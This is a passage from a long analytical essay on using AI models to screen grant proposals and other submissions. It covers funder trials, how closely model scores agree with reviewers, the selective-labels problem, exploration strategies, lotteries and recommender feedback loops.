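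The trial suggests that this is asking a lot. The funded project that the gate would have dropped was very different from what normally succeeds in the programme, and some of the remote reviewers also worried that its impact would be too local. The models flagged it, and both human reviewers agreed. The foundation picks these reviewers partly because they know what kind of project usually wins. That makes them efficient, but they may think an unusual proposal is weak for the same reason the models flagged it, which would make their review less useful as a second check.

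Deference may also have played a part, since the reviewers said that knowing an algorithm had flagged a proposal could prejudice them. But deference doesn't easily explain another of their mistakes. The foundation had mixed in 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and the reviewers knew that the pile included some of these. They still voted to discard one that went on to win a grant. It too was unlike the programme's usual winners. If the 13 were typical of unflagged proposals, only about one of them would have been a future winner. The sample is tiny, but it gives little reason to think that a quick human read will catch the good proposals that models miss.

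Reviewers can also score a proposal lower because of what its field lacks. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine one researcher who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers and another who wants to study a popular English-language system. The second has data, established measures and preliminary results, while the first might need a year to create the conditions for research. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels keep choosing on feasibility, languages that have been poorly studied will stay that way. A model trained on such scores would learn to prefer the second kind of proposal, even if it had no information about the applicants.

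The foundation plans to retrain its models every year, but as the gate removes weak proposals, fewer of them get a review score, which leaves the models fewer recent examples of the bottom class to learn from. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues propose to count the proposals the gate has dropped as bottom class, although no one has scored them. The experts who oversee the system would help curate these data. But if the gate had dropped a good proposal, retraining on it would teach the models to reject similar ones.

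Applicants get little help in finding such errors. The foundation can calculate how each section of a proposal affects its predicted class. In one published example, the proposal's score rose when the software left out the section on ethical and social issues. This helps explain the prediction, but telling the applicant to drop that section would be bad advice. As of 2024, applicants couldn't appeal against a rejection at the screening stage or resubmit their proposal in response to feedback, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call their main concern. Before the trial, the foundation had looked for gender and geographic bias in its past reviews and found no evidence of it. That is somewhat reassuring, but a study of past reviews can't rule out that the screening will introduce new biases.

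### The CRANE call

A British funding call in 2026 went much further with much less preparation. CRANE is a network of cyber security researchers funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI. In June it invited proposals for pilot projects lasting up to nine months, with about £580,000 available, enough for 11 projects of the largest size. On September 25, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before any human saw them.

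The call document from CRANE (2026) told applicants that CRANE might use AI tools in the "initial assessment" of proposals. It also promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. These two promises apply only to proposals that reach the reviewers and the panel, so CRANE could keep both and still let software reject half the proposals before anyone read them. An applicant could easily have taken the document to mean that a person would read every proposal.

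The document didn't name the tool or explain how it would score proposals. It was probably a general language model given instructions, since CRANE was still in the first of three planned phases and can't have had a large archive of scored proposals like the foundation's. In that case, CRANE would also have had no past results of its own to check the tool's accuracy against.

*Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, October 5, 2026) reports that CRANE committed to redoing the whole review, including the applications that the tool had passed, after a backlash from academics, who also criticised UKRI. If reviewers score all the proposals without knowing what the tool decided, CRANE could count how many of the rejected ones deserved funding. The "la Caixa" Foundation did much the same in its hidden trial, but before it used its tool to reject anyone.

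### How closely models agree with reviewers

The best available evidence on how a general language model would do at this job also dates from September 2026. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 2,267 applications to UKRI. The applications came from four calls in 2023, two run by EPSRC and two by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). All four were open to any topic in the council's field.

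UKRI assesses such applications in two steps. Expert reviewers first score each one from 1 to 6. Panel members then read the reviewers' comments and give each shortlisted application a preliminary score from 0 to 10, before meeting to agree on a ranking. The researchers had both sets of scores, but not the final ranking.

To protect the applicants' ideas, the researchers had to work in a secure computing environment with no internet connection, where they could run only medium-sized models. They gave the models UKRI's assessment criteria and the two sections of each application on its vision and approach. They gave them nothing about the team, the costs or data management, although the criteria covered these too. For the models that ran fast enough, the researchers asked for each score ten times with different wordings and averaged the results.

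All the models' scores were too high and bunched together. In the largest call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 (standard deviation 0.83), while those from the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged 4.86 (standard deviation 0.25). A funder that used this model to reject everything scoring below 4 would have rejected almost nothing. The scores can still be useful for ranking applications, so the researchers measured rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows Gemma's average correlations over the four calls.

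| Rank correlation between | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| The model and one person's scores | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two people's scores | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model agrees with individual reviewers slightly less than they agree with each other, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.24. Its correlation of 0.26 is with an average of several reviewers, which is easier to predict because averaging evens out their individual quirks, so it can't be fairly compared with the 0.24. The model falls much further behind panel members, partly because they, unlike the model, had all read the same reviewers' comments before they scored, which would have brought their opinions closer together.

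Sandström and Thelwall argue that disagreement among reviewers limits how well any outside system can match them. That is true, but the limit is higher than one might think. Suppose that each reviewer's score is the sum of a judgement that all reviewers share and a personal element that is unrelated to anyone else's. The correlation between two reviewers, c, is then the shared judgement's portion of the variance in scores:

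c = variance of shared judgement / total variance

The correlation between two reviewers is c = 0.24. A model that predicted the reviewers' shared judgement exactly would have a correlation of √c, or about 0.49, with any single reviewer. The best model reached 0.19, so noise in the reviews explains only part of its weak result, and a better model could score much higher.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the missing sections. Reviewers knew who was applying, but the model's input didn't include this information, and in music and film much of a forecast's accuracy came from knowing who was involved. Newer models might also do better, because Gemma 3 was well behind the best models of late 2026. However, Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier research in which medium-sized models judged academic work nearly as well as larger ones.

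### What the correlations allow

Thelwall and colleagues also put the result in terms of pairs. If two applications have different average reviewer scores, the model would pick the higher-scored one 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% for guessing.

For a gate, the share of strong applications it rejects matters more. The correlation of 0.26 gives an estimate of that share, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves. Suppose a funder wants the fifth of applications that reviewers would score highest, which is close to UKRI's success rate. If it first rejects the half that the model scores lowest, as CRANE's tool did, it would lose about 35% of that top fifth. Rejecting half at random would lose 50%. A single human reviewer in the model's place would lose about 30%, if the top fifth is set by the average score of three other reviewers who agree with each other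 as little as UKRI's do.

The model is almost as good a gatekeeper as one human reviewer, but no sensible funder would let one reviewer reject half the applications unchecked. If the funder rejects only the 15% that the model scores lowest, it loses about 7% of the applications it wanted, and people could recover some of those by reviewing the rejections. So the size of the cut matters at least as much as the choice of model. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than Gemma, but it would have had to be far more accurate to reject half the applications safely.

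Thelwall and colleagues see a similar role for models. They think the correlations are too weak for a model to replace experts on the final panel, but that it might help find the weakest proposals, replace one of several reviewers, or give a second opinion when someone suspects bias. A model might even decide alone where grants are too small to justify the cost of expert review, or where funders now draw lots. Replacing a lottery with a model makes sense if the only aim is to fund the proposals that experts prefer. But some funders draw lots to avoid favouritism and bias, and a model that favours certain groups or topics would bring those problems back.

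They also argue that people may be more open than models to an emerging problem, such as a new virus, and more likely to consider the needs of a whole field. They don't test this, and human panels have their own habits. Their point about responsibility is stronger. UKRI now leaves most of the judgement to the academics it recruits. If it relied on a model instead, UKRI itself would have to answer for the model's choices.

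A UKRI grant of £106,078, announced in The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, pays several of the same researchers to continue the project. They will test models as a filter for weak proposals, a third reviewer, a summariser of other reviews, and a team of specialists that each score one criterion. They will also simulate real panels using both funded and unfunded applications.

### What the models respond to

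An older set of proposals gave similar results. Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are open to the public as official documents. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. Gemma 3 27B again did best, with a correlation of 0.33 when it read only the titles and summaries. Thelwall and colleagues report that its correlation fell to 0.24 when it read the full proposals. A human expert should judge a project better after reading the methods, so the model was probably responding more to the topic and general style than to the details of the science. With only 142 proposals, though, the drop could also be due to chance.

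In a 1997 study of these applications, Wennerås and Wold showed that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores from the same reviewers. A model that matched the reviewers' scores perfectly would also have reproduced their bias.

The models' assessments also agreed with each other more than with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.34. They seem to reflect a shared standard for a good proposal that differs somewhat from the experts' standard. A funder that consults three general models therefore gets less information than three independent assessments would provide.

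Thorne and colleagues tested which weaknesses a model detects by planting flaws in six real EPSRC proposals. They used 42 kinds of flaw, including inflated budgets, missing cost justifications, compressed timetables and unexplained abbreviations. They then had an open-weight model from OpenAI review each version, and other models judged whether the review had criticised the planted flaw.

The model was good at detecting when a proposal no longer fitted the call or when its parts didn't match, but it mostly missed problems of clarity. It did best when it read the proposal in sections. Having it play five characters, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, worked no better than having it read the whole text once. Experienced UKRI reviewers found most of its comments valid but too focused on whether the proposal followed the rules. All six proposals came from computer science, so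 results might differ in other fields. A screening tool that performed this way would be better at enforcing a call's requirements than at finding the best research. It could still be useful to a funder that only wants to remove applications that don't qualify.

Specialised calls may be easier to predict. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of proposals to use equipment at a physics facility, where correlations between models and experts ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and instrument. Proposals for time on the same instrument are easier to compare than projects from across engineering or social science. The "la Caixa" programme, which covers only biomedicine and has a stable format, probably shares some of this advantage.

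### Papers

AI mostly plays an advisory role in reviewing scientific papers. Sandström and Thelwall write that only a few computer science conferences and one publisher formally support the use of language models in peer review. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, offers reviewers AI suggestions on their first reviews, but the reviewers still judge the papers. Of the reviewers who accepted the feedback, 27% changed their reviews.

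Publishers also use software to screen manuscripts before review, though mostly not to predict approval. In 2024, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues described tools that check for plagiarism, manipulated figures, poor language and conflicts of interest. One product advertised a check of "research quality", which in practice looked for items such as a statement about the paper's data or funding. Authors can dispute a rejection based on a manipulated figure much more easily than one based on a low predicted score, because they can examine the specific fault.

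Models can predict, with weak to moderate accuracy, how experts will rate a published article, even from the title and abstract alone. No one can properly evaluate a paper from its abstract, and Sandström and Thelwall call these scores guesses. They suggest that models may have learned which topics and methods reviewers in a field tend to value. An editor who used the scores to reject submissions would be judging papers largely by their subject. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that if reviewers mark down clumsy English, a model that measures readability could put authors who aren't native speakers at a disadvantage before anyone has considered their findings.

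The distinction between advising and deciding is hard to enforce. Sandström and Thelwall note that reviewers often ask language models for help even when a journal or conference has told them not to. If a busy reviewer pastes in a paper and copies the model's verdict, that verdict in effect becomes the reviewer's vote, and the editor has no way of knowing how much weight to give it. But unlike an unfunded project, a rejected paper already exists, so its authors can send it to another journal.

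### What funders permit

The European Research Council bans reviewers from delegating evaluation to AI. According to Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health and the Australian Research Council have prohibited using generative AI to analyse proposals and write reviews because of worries about accuracy, confidentiality and bias. UKRI lets applicants, but not reviewers, use generative AI. Thorne and colleagues think this asymmetry will lead to worse reviews or longer waits as applications multiply.

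These bans apply to the people who write reviews, but leave open what a funder may do before it recruits them. UKRI is now experimenting with that earlier stage. It wants to cut the time it takes to process grants by at least half by 2031, and from October 2026 it is introducing eight measures to speed up decisions. Under one of these, its own staff will sort applications when they arrive and reject some without external review. UKRI says that human judgement will remain central, but its staff may know much less about a subject than an external reviewer, so they could reject an unusual proposal as easily as a model could.

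Other measures move some of the assessment to universities and applicants. UKRI will limit applications more often where it expects many, and one recent scheme allowed each research organisation to lead only one bid. Universities then have to choose which researchers may apply, and Salmon cites a review for UKRI which warned that they may have less experience of selecting proposals. UKRI will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of applications, which reduces the need to screen proposals before review.

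UKRI is treating AI more cautiously than CRANE did. It plans to start with a retrospective trial that compares a model's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. No applicant can lose a grant in such a trial, and UKRI will be able to see which successful applications the model would have rejected. It won't be able to tell whether the model was right about the unsuccessful ones, because it has no results from research it didn't fund.

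## How a gate hides its own mistakes, and how exploration reveals them

A funder learns how a project turns out only if it pays for the project, and a studio learns what a film earns only if it makes the film. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains it with bail hearings, in which the court finds out whether a defendant would come back only if the judge releases them.

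In formal terms, a predictor gives each work x a score f(x), and the gate admits the work if the score reaches a threshold t. Let y be 1 if the work succeeds and 0 if it fails. The gate's owner then knows:

x and y, if f(x) ≥ t

x only, if f(x) < t

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never occur. An unmade film, for example, has no box office revenue to discover. Patients who skip a diagnostic test still either have the disease or don't, and a hospital could test some of them later. Testing them is worthwhile because judging a diagnostic model only on patients with a recorded diagnosis can badly distort estimates of how it will perform on everyone else, according to research cited in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).

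### Twenty missing successes

Suppose a company produces audio dramas so cheaply that it can make most of the scripts it receives. Each year it gets 800 scripts of a familiar kind and 200 of an unfamiliar kind, and 10% of each kind would succeed with listeners. A script is worth producing if it has at least an 8% chance of success, so the company sets its threshold there. It has made thousands of familiar dramas, and its predictor correctly gives scripts of that kind a 10% chance. But it has made only 25 unfamiliar ones, of which one succeeded, so the predictor gives that kind a 4% chance.

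This can happen by chance, without prejudice or faulty software. If the true success rate is 10%, a batch of 25 scripts will contain at most one success about 27% of the time.

The gate admits the 800 familiar scripts, and 80 succeed. It rejects the 200 unfamiliar ones, 20 of which would have succeeded. An auditor who compares forecasts with results will see a predicted success rate of 10% and an actual rate of 10%, so the predictor looks perfectly calibrated. Every recorded success also passed the gate. The company's records would be the same if none of the unfamiliar scripts would have succeeded, or if all 200 would have. The gate actually finds 80% of the potential successes, but the auditor can only tell that the share is between 29% (80 out of 280) and 100% (80 out of 80).

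Statisticians call a range like this partial identification. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) works out what one can learn in a harder situation, where a person such as a judge chose the cases after seeing information that the algorithm lacks. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says the general difficulty arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

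Lakkaraju and colleagues got further by using disagreements between judges. If courts assign cases more or less at random, a lenient judge releases many defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed. Researchers can then let an algorithm choose which of the lenient judge's released defendants to jail, until it is as strict as the strict judge, and compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to return. A company with several script readers of differing leniency could run the same comparison. But it would show only what would happen if the most lenient reader became stricter, not how the scripts that every reader turned down would have done. A company that uses a single predictor with a single threshold has no disagreements to compare.

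### Why retraining doesn't help

New results won't correct the predictor's estimate for unfamiliar scripts, because they all come from the 800 familiar ones. After ten years of retraining, the company will have 8,000 more familiar outcomes and the same 25 unfamiliar ones, so the estimate will still be 4%.

Retraining can even make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the right one as its settings allow. The paper mainly studies populations that change in response to a model, but this result holds even if nobody changes. In its example, everyone would succeed, and 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. A model that starts out slightly favouring the small group accepts only that group, and every member succeeds. Retraining then pushes the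 model to favour the small group as strongly as it can, which also makes it predict failure for the other 90% as strongly as it can. The model has only one adjustable number and cannot represent everyone succeeding. A more flexible model might do less damage, but it would still have no data on 90% of the population.

Their remedy is to assume a range for each rejected person's chance of success and train the model against the worst case in that range. In a simulated lending market, a model trained this way performed almost as well as one that saw every outcome. But the guarantee weakens as the gate rejects more people and the range widens, so it offers least to a company that rejects most of what it receives and knows little about what it rejected.

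Logging the rejected scripts as failures would be worse than leaving them out of the data. After a year, the company's record for the unfamiliar kind would show one success in 225, or 0.4%. The predictor's original guess rested on 25 cases, so anyone could see that it was shaky. The new one would appear to rest on 225, although the company would have learned nothing. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe this labeling as a common way to train software that screens job applicants, and the "la Caixa" Foundation's retraining plan carries a similar risk.

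### Letting some rejected scripts through

The company can get the missing evidence through exploration, which means admitting some low-scored or uncertain works to see how they fare. Suppose it produces 20 of the 200 unfamiliar scripts each year, chosen at random. At the true success rate of 10%, an average of two will succeed each year. The table compares the predictor's estimate for the unfamiliar kind under the three policies.

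| End of year | Retraining only | Rejections logged as failures | 20 scripts admitted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 in 25 (4%) | 1 in 25 (4%) | 1 in 25 (4%) |
| 1 | 1 in 25 (4%) | 1 in 225 (0.4%) | 3 in 45 (6.7%) |
| 2 | 1 in 25 (4%) | 1 in 425 (0.2%) | 5 in 65 (7.7%) |
| 3 | 1 in 25 (4%) | 1 in 625 (0.2%) | 7 in 85 (8.2%) |

In the third year the estimate passes 8%, and the gate opens to all 200 unfamiliar scripts. The draw also gives the company a direct estimate of its false rejections. Each script in the draw represents ten, so if two of the 20 succeed, about 20 of the 200 would have succeeded.

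Actual results would fluctuate more. If the true rate is 10%, there is only a 56% chance that the estimate will be at or above the 8% threshold at the end of the third year, so a company that gave up then would often go back to its mistake. The opposite error is much less likely. If the predictor was right and the true rate is 4%, the estimate has about a 3% chance of clearing the threshold at that point.

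Exploration can also reduce the number of successes. Suppose the company has no extra money for experiments, so each exploratory script takes a slot from a familiar one. If both kinds succeed 10% of the time, the swap loses nothing on average. If unfamiliar scripts succeed only 4% of the time, the 60 slots used over three years produce an average of 2.4 successes instead of six. That loss of 3.6 successes is small compared with the risk of losing 20 every year, but the tradeoff is this favorable only because the dramas are cheap and unfamiliar scripts are plentiful.

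### A bonus for uncertainty

A random draw treats all the rejected scripts alike. The upper-confidence-bound rule instead directs exploration to the works whose prospects are least certain, by adding a bonus to each score:

score = predicted chance of success + α × uncertainty

The number α sets how much weight learning gets in the score. A common choice is 1.96, which makes the score the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the gate scores each work by the most optimistic forecast that is reasonable given the evidence.

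The uncertainty in a success rate p observed in n cases is its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). With one success in 25, this is 3.9 percentage points, so the unfamiliar scripts score 4% + 1.96 × 3.9%, or 11.7%. If the company has 5,000 past results for familiar scripts, their score rises only from 10% to 10.8%. The unfamiliar scripts now clear the threshold and rank ahead of the familiar ones. But the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the company makes another 75 unfamiliar dramas and only three succeed, the record becomes four in 100 and the score falls to 7.8%, which is below the threshold again.

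This works best if results arrive quickly. All 200 unfamiliar scripts score 11.7%, so the gate would admit every one of them before the company learned how the first had done. If their true rate was 4%, the company would forgo 12 successes in one year. A company that must wait a year for results would do better to cap the number of exploratory works and draw them at random so that they represent the rest.

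### Exploration in hiring

Li, Raymond and Bergman tested the rule on 88,666 job applications that a large American company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of the applicants based on their résumés alone. The company hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

The researchers trained two models on the outcomes of interviews from 2016 and 2017, then used both to select candidates from later applicants. The standard model selected those with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added an upper-confidence-bound bonus to this prediction, which was larger for candidates with unusual characteristics, and larger still if those characteristics had varied little in the training data. Both models selected as many people as the recruiters had and updated their data after every 100 applicants.

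The company had never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so the researchers had to estimate how those candidates would have done. They began with candidates the company had interviewed. In this group, candidates with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired, but candidates of the type recruiters preferred did no better than the others, and perhaps slightly worse.

That comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who might have been good at weeding out hopeless candidates before the interview. The researchers therefore estimated outcomes for the whole pool by giving extra weight to interviewed candidates who resembled the models' choices. If recruiters interviewed only one in ten candidates of a certain kind, each one they interviewed counts as ten. This assumes that recruiters weren't acting on information missing from the data, which is plausible here because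 they never met the applicants and saw little beyond a standardised résumé.

The company had also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. The strict recruiters' choices did no better in interviews, although they should have if recruiters could spot hidden weaknesses. The differences in leniency also let the researchers look at borderline candidates, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these candidates, 8.5% with high upper-confidence-bound scores were hired, against 6.3% with low scores. The difference is in the expected direction, but its margin of error is large enough that it could be due to chance.

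The table shows the main results for the later applicants. The hiring rates for the two models come from the weighting method.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, of those chosen for interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic, of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women, of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters by the company's own standard. Compared with the recruiters, the standard model cut the share of Black and Hispanic candidates by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it without having diversity as a goal. Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's data lowered its share to 14%, still above the recruiters'. Requiring the standard model to match the make-up of the applicant pool worked badly, and only about 10% of its choices would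 have been hired. Li and colleagues think this is because a quota forces the model to pick the same number from each group whether strong candidates are scarce or plentiful.

The study is weaker evidence that exploration helps a model learn. Neither model visibly learned during the 16 months, so the researchers simulated larger changes. In one simulation, a group of applicants improved steadily until every member would be hired. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the standard model. The standard model eventually detected it too, because it still selected a few people from the group, which a gate with a hard threshold might never do. When the simulated quality of a group fell, the exploring model sharply reduced the number it selected.

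The models also never ran live, so they could learn only from candidates whom both they and the recruiters had chosen. Being hired is itself a form of approval, by managers who may have their own biases. Performance ratings existed for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, too few to show reliably who was good at the job.

### From résumés to films and proposals

Li and colleagues suggest that the same approach could suit other decisions, including research funding. But an interview takes a few hours of staff time and gives an answer within weeks, while a film can cost tens of millions of dollars and take years, and a research project may take even longer to show its worth. A studio that makes a dozen films a year could need decades to collect the 60 exploratory results that the audio company gets in three years.

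In hiring, recruiters also disagreed, so candidates with poor prospects sometimes got an interview anyway. The weighting method depends on those cases. A strict threshold allows no such exceptions, and if a predictor lets through no unfamiliar films, reweighting can't produce an estimate for them.

A company gets only one employee from each hire, but one hit film or important discovery can make up for many failures. This strengthens the case for exploring, because an unfamiliar kind of work that rarely succeeds may still be worth backing if its successes are very large. But finding out takes more trials, because the result depends on a few rare cases. Luck makes it harder still. In the Music Lab experiment, the same song could do well in one group of listeners and badly in another, so a single flop is weak evidence about that kind of song.

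Gatekeepers can avoid some of this by exploring at a cheaper stage. The "la Caixa" Foundation, for example, could send a random tenth of the proposals it drops to full review. In 2025 that would have meant about eight proposals and 24 reviews. The foundation would learn very slowly if it counted only grant winners. Its hidden trial found one winner among 86 dropped proposals, so a sample of eight a year would find another about once a decade. It would learn more from review scores. If the eight proposals scored as badly as predicted every year, the foundation would have good reason to trust its gate, at least as a forecast of what its reviewers think. Similarly, a studio could pay for a staged reading or a short film before committing to a feature. Audience reactions to these are a poorer guide than box office, but much better than no evidence.

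### What human rescue can correct

Many gates let people overrule the predictor, which seems to offer the same benefit as exploration without the waste of random selection. Their judgment is useful when they have information the model lacks. A script reader may notice that the software misclassified a satire as a failed thriller, and a scientist may recognise an important method under an unusual name.

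Human reviewers are less useful when they share the model's blind spot, as the "la Caixa" reviewers seem to have done with the unusual proposal that later won a grant. In the hiring study, the exploring model and a model of the recruiters' preferences disagreed about some interviewed candidates. The company hired 16% to 20% of those the exploring model favoured and 4% to 6% of those the recruiter model favoured. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which companies did worse when managers made exceptions to an algorithm's recommendations. Recruiters skimming résumés may be worse judges than specialists reading proposals, but these results are a reason not to assume that human exceptions are improvements.

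Skilled rescuers create a different problem because the work they choose isn't typical. Suppose readers at the audio company rescue ten of the 200 unfamiliar scripts and three succeed. Added to the old record, this makes four successes in 35, or 11%, and the predictor starts letting all unfamiliar scripts through. That is the right decision if 10% of the 200 would have succeeded. But if the true rate is 4%, only eight of the 200 were good, and the readers found three of them. The gate would then be open to a kind of script that isn't worth producing. The company can avoid this by recording which scripts its readers rescued and keeping them separate from those it drew at random.

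Expert judgements can also fill in missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding to a model's training data cases on which experts consistently agree, on the assumption that their agreement reflects knowledge. This assumption is reasonable for obvious cases, such as a script with half its pages missing. But when experts all reject a strange but complete script, they might be acting on knowledge or on a shared habit, and their votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

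### Partial lotteries

Some research funders already use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove proposals below a quality threshold and the funder draws winners from the rest. According to The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), funding schemes in New Zealand, Switzerland and Germany have adopted them. Adrien Peyrache, the neuroscientist who wrote the article, is trying to introduce one in a small Canadian programme for sleep research. He describes sitting on a panel that discussed some applications for the fourth or fifth time without ever funding them. He argues that luck has always played a part in choosing among proposals above a certain level of quality, and that a lottery makes this explicit and saves time. UKRI's reviewers agree only weakly with each other, so he is probably right about the luck.

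The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany ran one of the more informative trials in "Experiment!", a scheme for risky research in the natural, technical and life sciences. Knoke, writing for the foundation, reports that it funded 183 projects between 2013 and 2021, from more than 5,000 applicants. *Everyone Is Equal in the Lottery Drum* lists the faults of peer review that the scheme was meant to address, including that reviewers avoid risk and that money tends to go to those who already have it. In later rounds, the foundation drew additional winners by lottery alongside those the jury chose, which gave it two groups of winners from the same pool of applicants.

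The funded projects became noticeably more diverse, according to DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, with more winners who were women, early in their careers or from less common subjects. The mix of applicants stayed much the same, so the change probably came from how the foundation chose. Some jury members had reservations at first, but all of them came to favour the process, and no applicant complained.

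Since 2022, the British Academy has used a partial lottery to award small grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Its assessors had too many applications, and the Academy says the draw is also less open to unconscious bias. After four rounds, Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants found the outcome easier to accept. A draw will pick more minority scholars if more of them enter it, so the results don't show whether assessors had been biased before. The rise in applications may itself be a benefit if people had stayed away because they expected unfair treatment. The British Academy's *Promising results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* cautioned that later rounds might turn out differently,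 and two independent academics are analysing the full trial.

Funders have had several objections to lotteries. The "la Caixa" Foundation feared that a draw would fund immature proposals, though a stricter quality threshold would exclude most of them. Before extending its own trial, the Volkswagen Foundation found little experience to draw on, since New Zealand's lottery had decided only three to 11 grants a year. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) found both sceptics and supporters among participants in a trial that distributed money for improving research culture partly by lot. UKRI's eight new measures don't include a lottery, although Salmon notes that one of them gives programme directors more freedom over how they assess applications.

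A funder can use a lottery of this kind to test whether its reviewers' finer distinctions are worth making. If projects from the draw do as well as those the jury picked, the jury's ranking added little. The Volkswagen Foundation planned to make this comparison by studying the results and quality of completed projects. A gatekeeper would learn much more from that than from the winners' demographics.

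But the draw includes only proposals above the threshold, and a gate's false rejections lie below it. If the audio company held a lottery among its 800 familiar scripts, it would learn nothing about the other 200. To find its mistakes, a funder would have to include a few proposals it had already decided to reject. That is harder to defend in public, particularly to an applicant who cleared the threshold and lost the draw. Funders are also discussing methods that put the lottery first, and the Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods* describes a session on them. If reviewers see only the proposals that win an initial draw, an unusual proposal has the same chance as any other of being read. But it then has to satisfy the same reviewers, so the funder still won't learn what became of the research they disliked.

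### Questions that aren't ready to compete

Exploration can only help submitted works. Trattner and LaRosa are concerned with research questions that never lead to a submission, such as one about news systems in a language with few speakers. In November 2026 they proposed limited preparation grants for such questions, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work would resolve.

A 2018 study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands who had just won a grant with others who had just missed one on almost identical scores. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further funding, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The researchers didn't find that the first grant widened the gap by making better work possible. If winning one grant makes it easier to win the next even without better work,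 the funding records a predictor learns from will seem to confirm its past choices whether or not they were right.

AI may make this worse. As language models make it easier to write a polished application, panels may give more weight to preliminary data and past grants, which are harder to fake but depend on earlier funding. Trattner and LaRosa accept that experience matters, but they want universities to support promising questions early, instead of concentrating help on the applications most likely to bring in money. UKRI's limits on applications per university will probably make universities more tempted to favour those applications.

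A preparation grant, like the upper-confidence-bound rule, is a way to gain information. It costs less than funding the full project, and even a disappointing result can be useful, for example by showing that no suitable data exist. It also avoids a weakness of the bonus, which goes to anything statistically unusual, whether or not anyone needs it. Trattner and LaRosa point to the James Lind Alliance, in which patients, carers and clinicians decide together which unanswered health questions matter most. Someone would still have to choose among the applications for preparation grants, and reviewers who prefer familiar questions might favor them here too. A funder could award a few of these grants by random draw, which would cost little compared with funding full projects at random.

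Experience with US pilot grants suggests some practical limits. Shafer and Aswani (2026), in *The False Hope of Pilot Grants in a Politicized Era*, write that such grants let them hire assistants and build datasets that led to several publications. But they think the later benefits have become much less certain, because the Trump administration has frozen and cut federal funding and added controversial criteria to the review process. Pilot grants also often don't cover salaries. Such grants suit researchers whose universities already pay them, but would do little for someone with no other income who has to spend a year building a dataset.

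## What recommender systems have done to variety

Researchers know far more about how recommender systems affect variety than about how gates do. An online shop can show recommendations to some customers, withhold them from others and compare what the two groups buy, but a studio can't measure how audiences would have responded to the films it turned down. Recommenders only rank works that already exist, so their effects may be milder than a gate's, or just different. But both learn from approval data that their own earlier selections helped to create.

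### The feedback loop

Suppose a music service trains a model on its listeners' past plays and uses it to rank songs for each of them. The listeners mostly play songs near the top. The service adds these plays to its data, retrains the model and shows each listener a new ranking. The new plays reflect both what listeners like and what the old model ranked highly, and the data don't separate the two. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017).

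An item's position affects the data because people click more often on items near the top of a list. Chaney and colleagues approximate the effect by multiplying an item's appeal by a weight that depends on its position, n:

weight = n^(−0.8)

The weight is 1 for first place, 0.57 for second and 0.16 for tenth. If two songs are equally appealing and plays follow these weights, the song in first place gets 100 plays for every 16 the song in tenth place gets. A model that counts plays and ignores positions will treat the first song as about six times as popular as the other, and will probably rank it first again.

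Popularity also affects recommendations through collaborative filtering, the most common method in online retail. A collaborative filter finds customers with similar histories and recommends what they bought, as in Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought". It can't recommend a song that nobody has played, however much people would enjoy it. A content-based recommender can suggest such a song because it compares descriptions of the works, such as their genre or sound.

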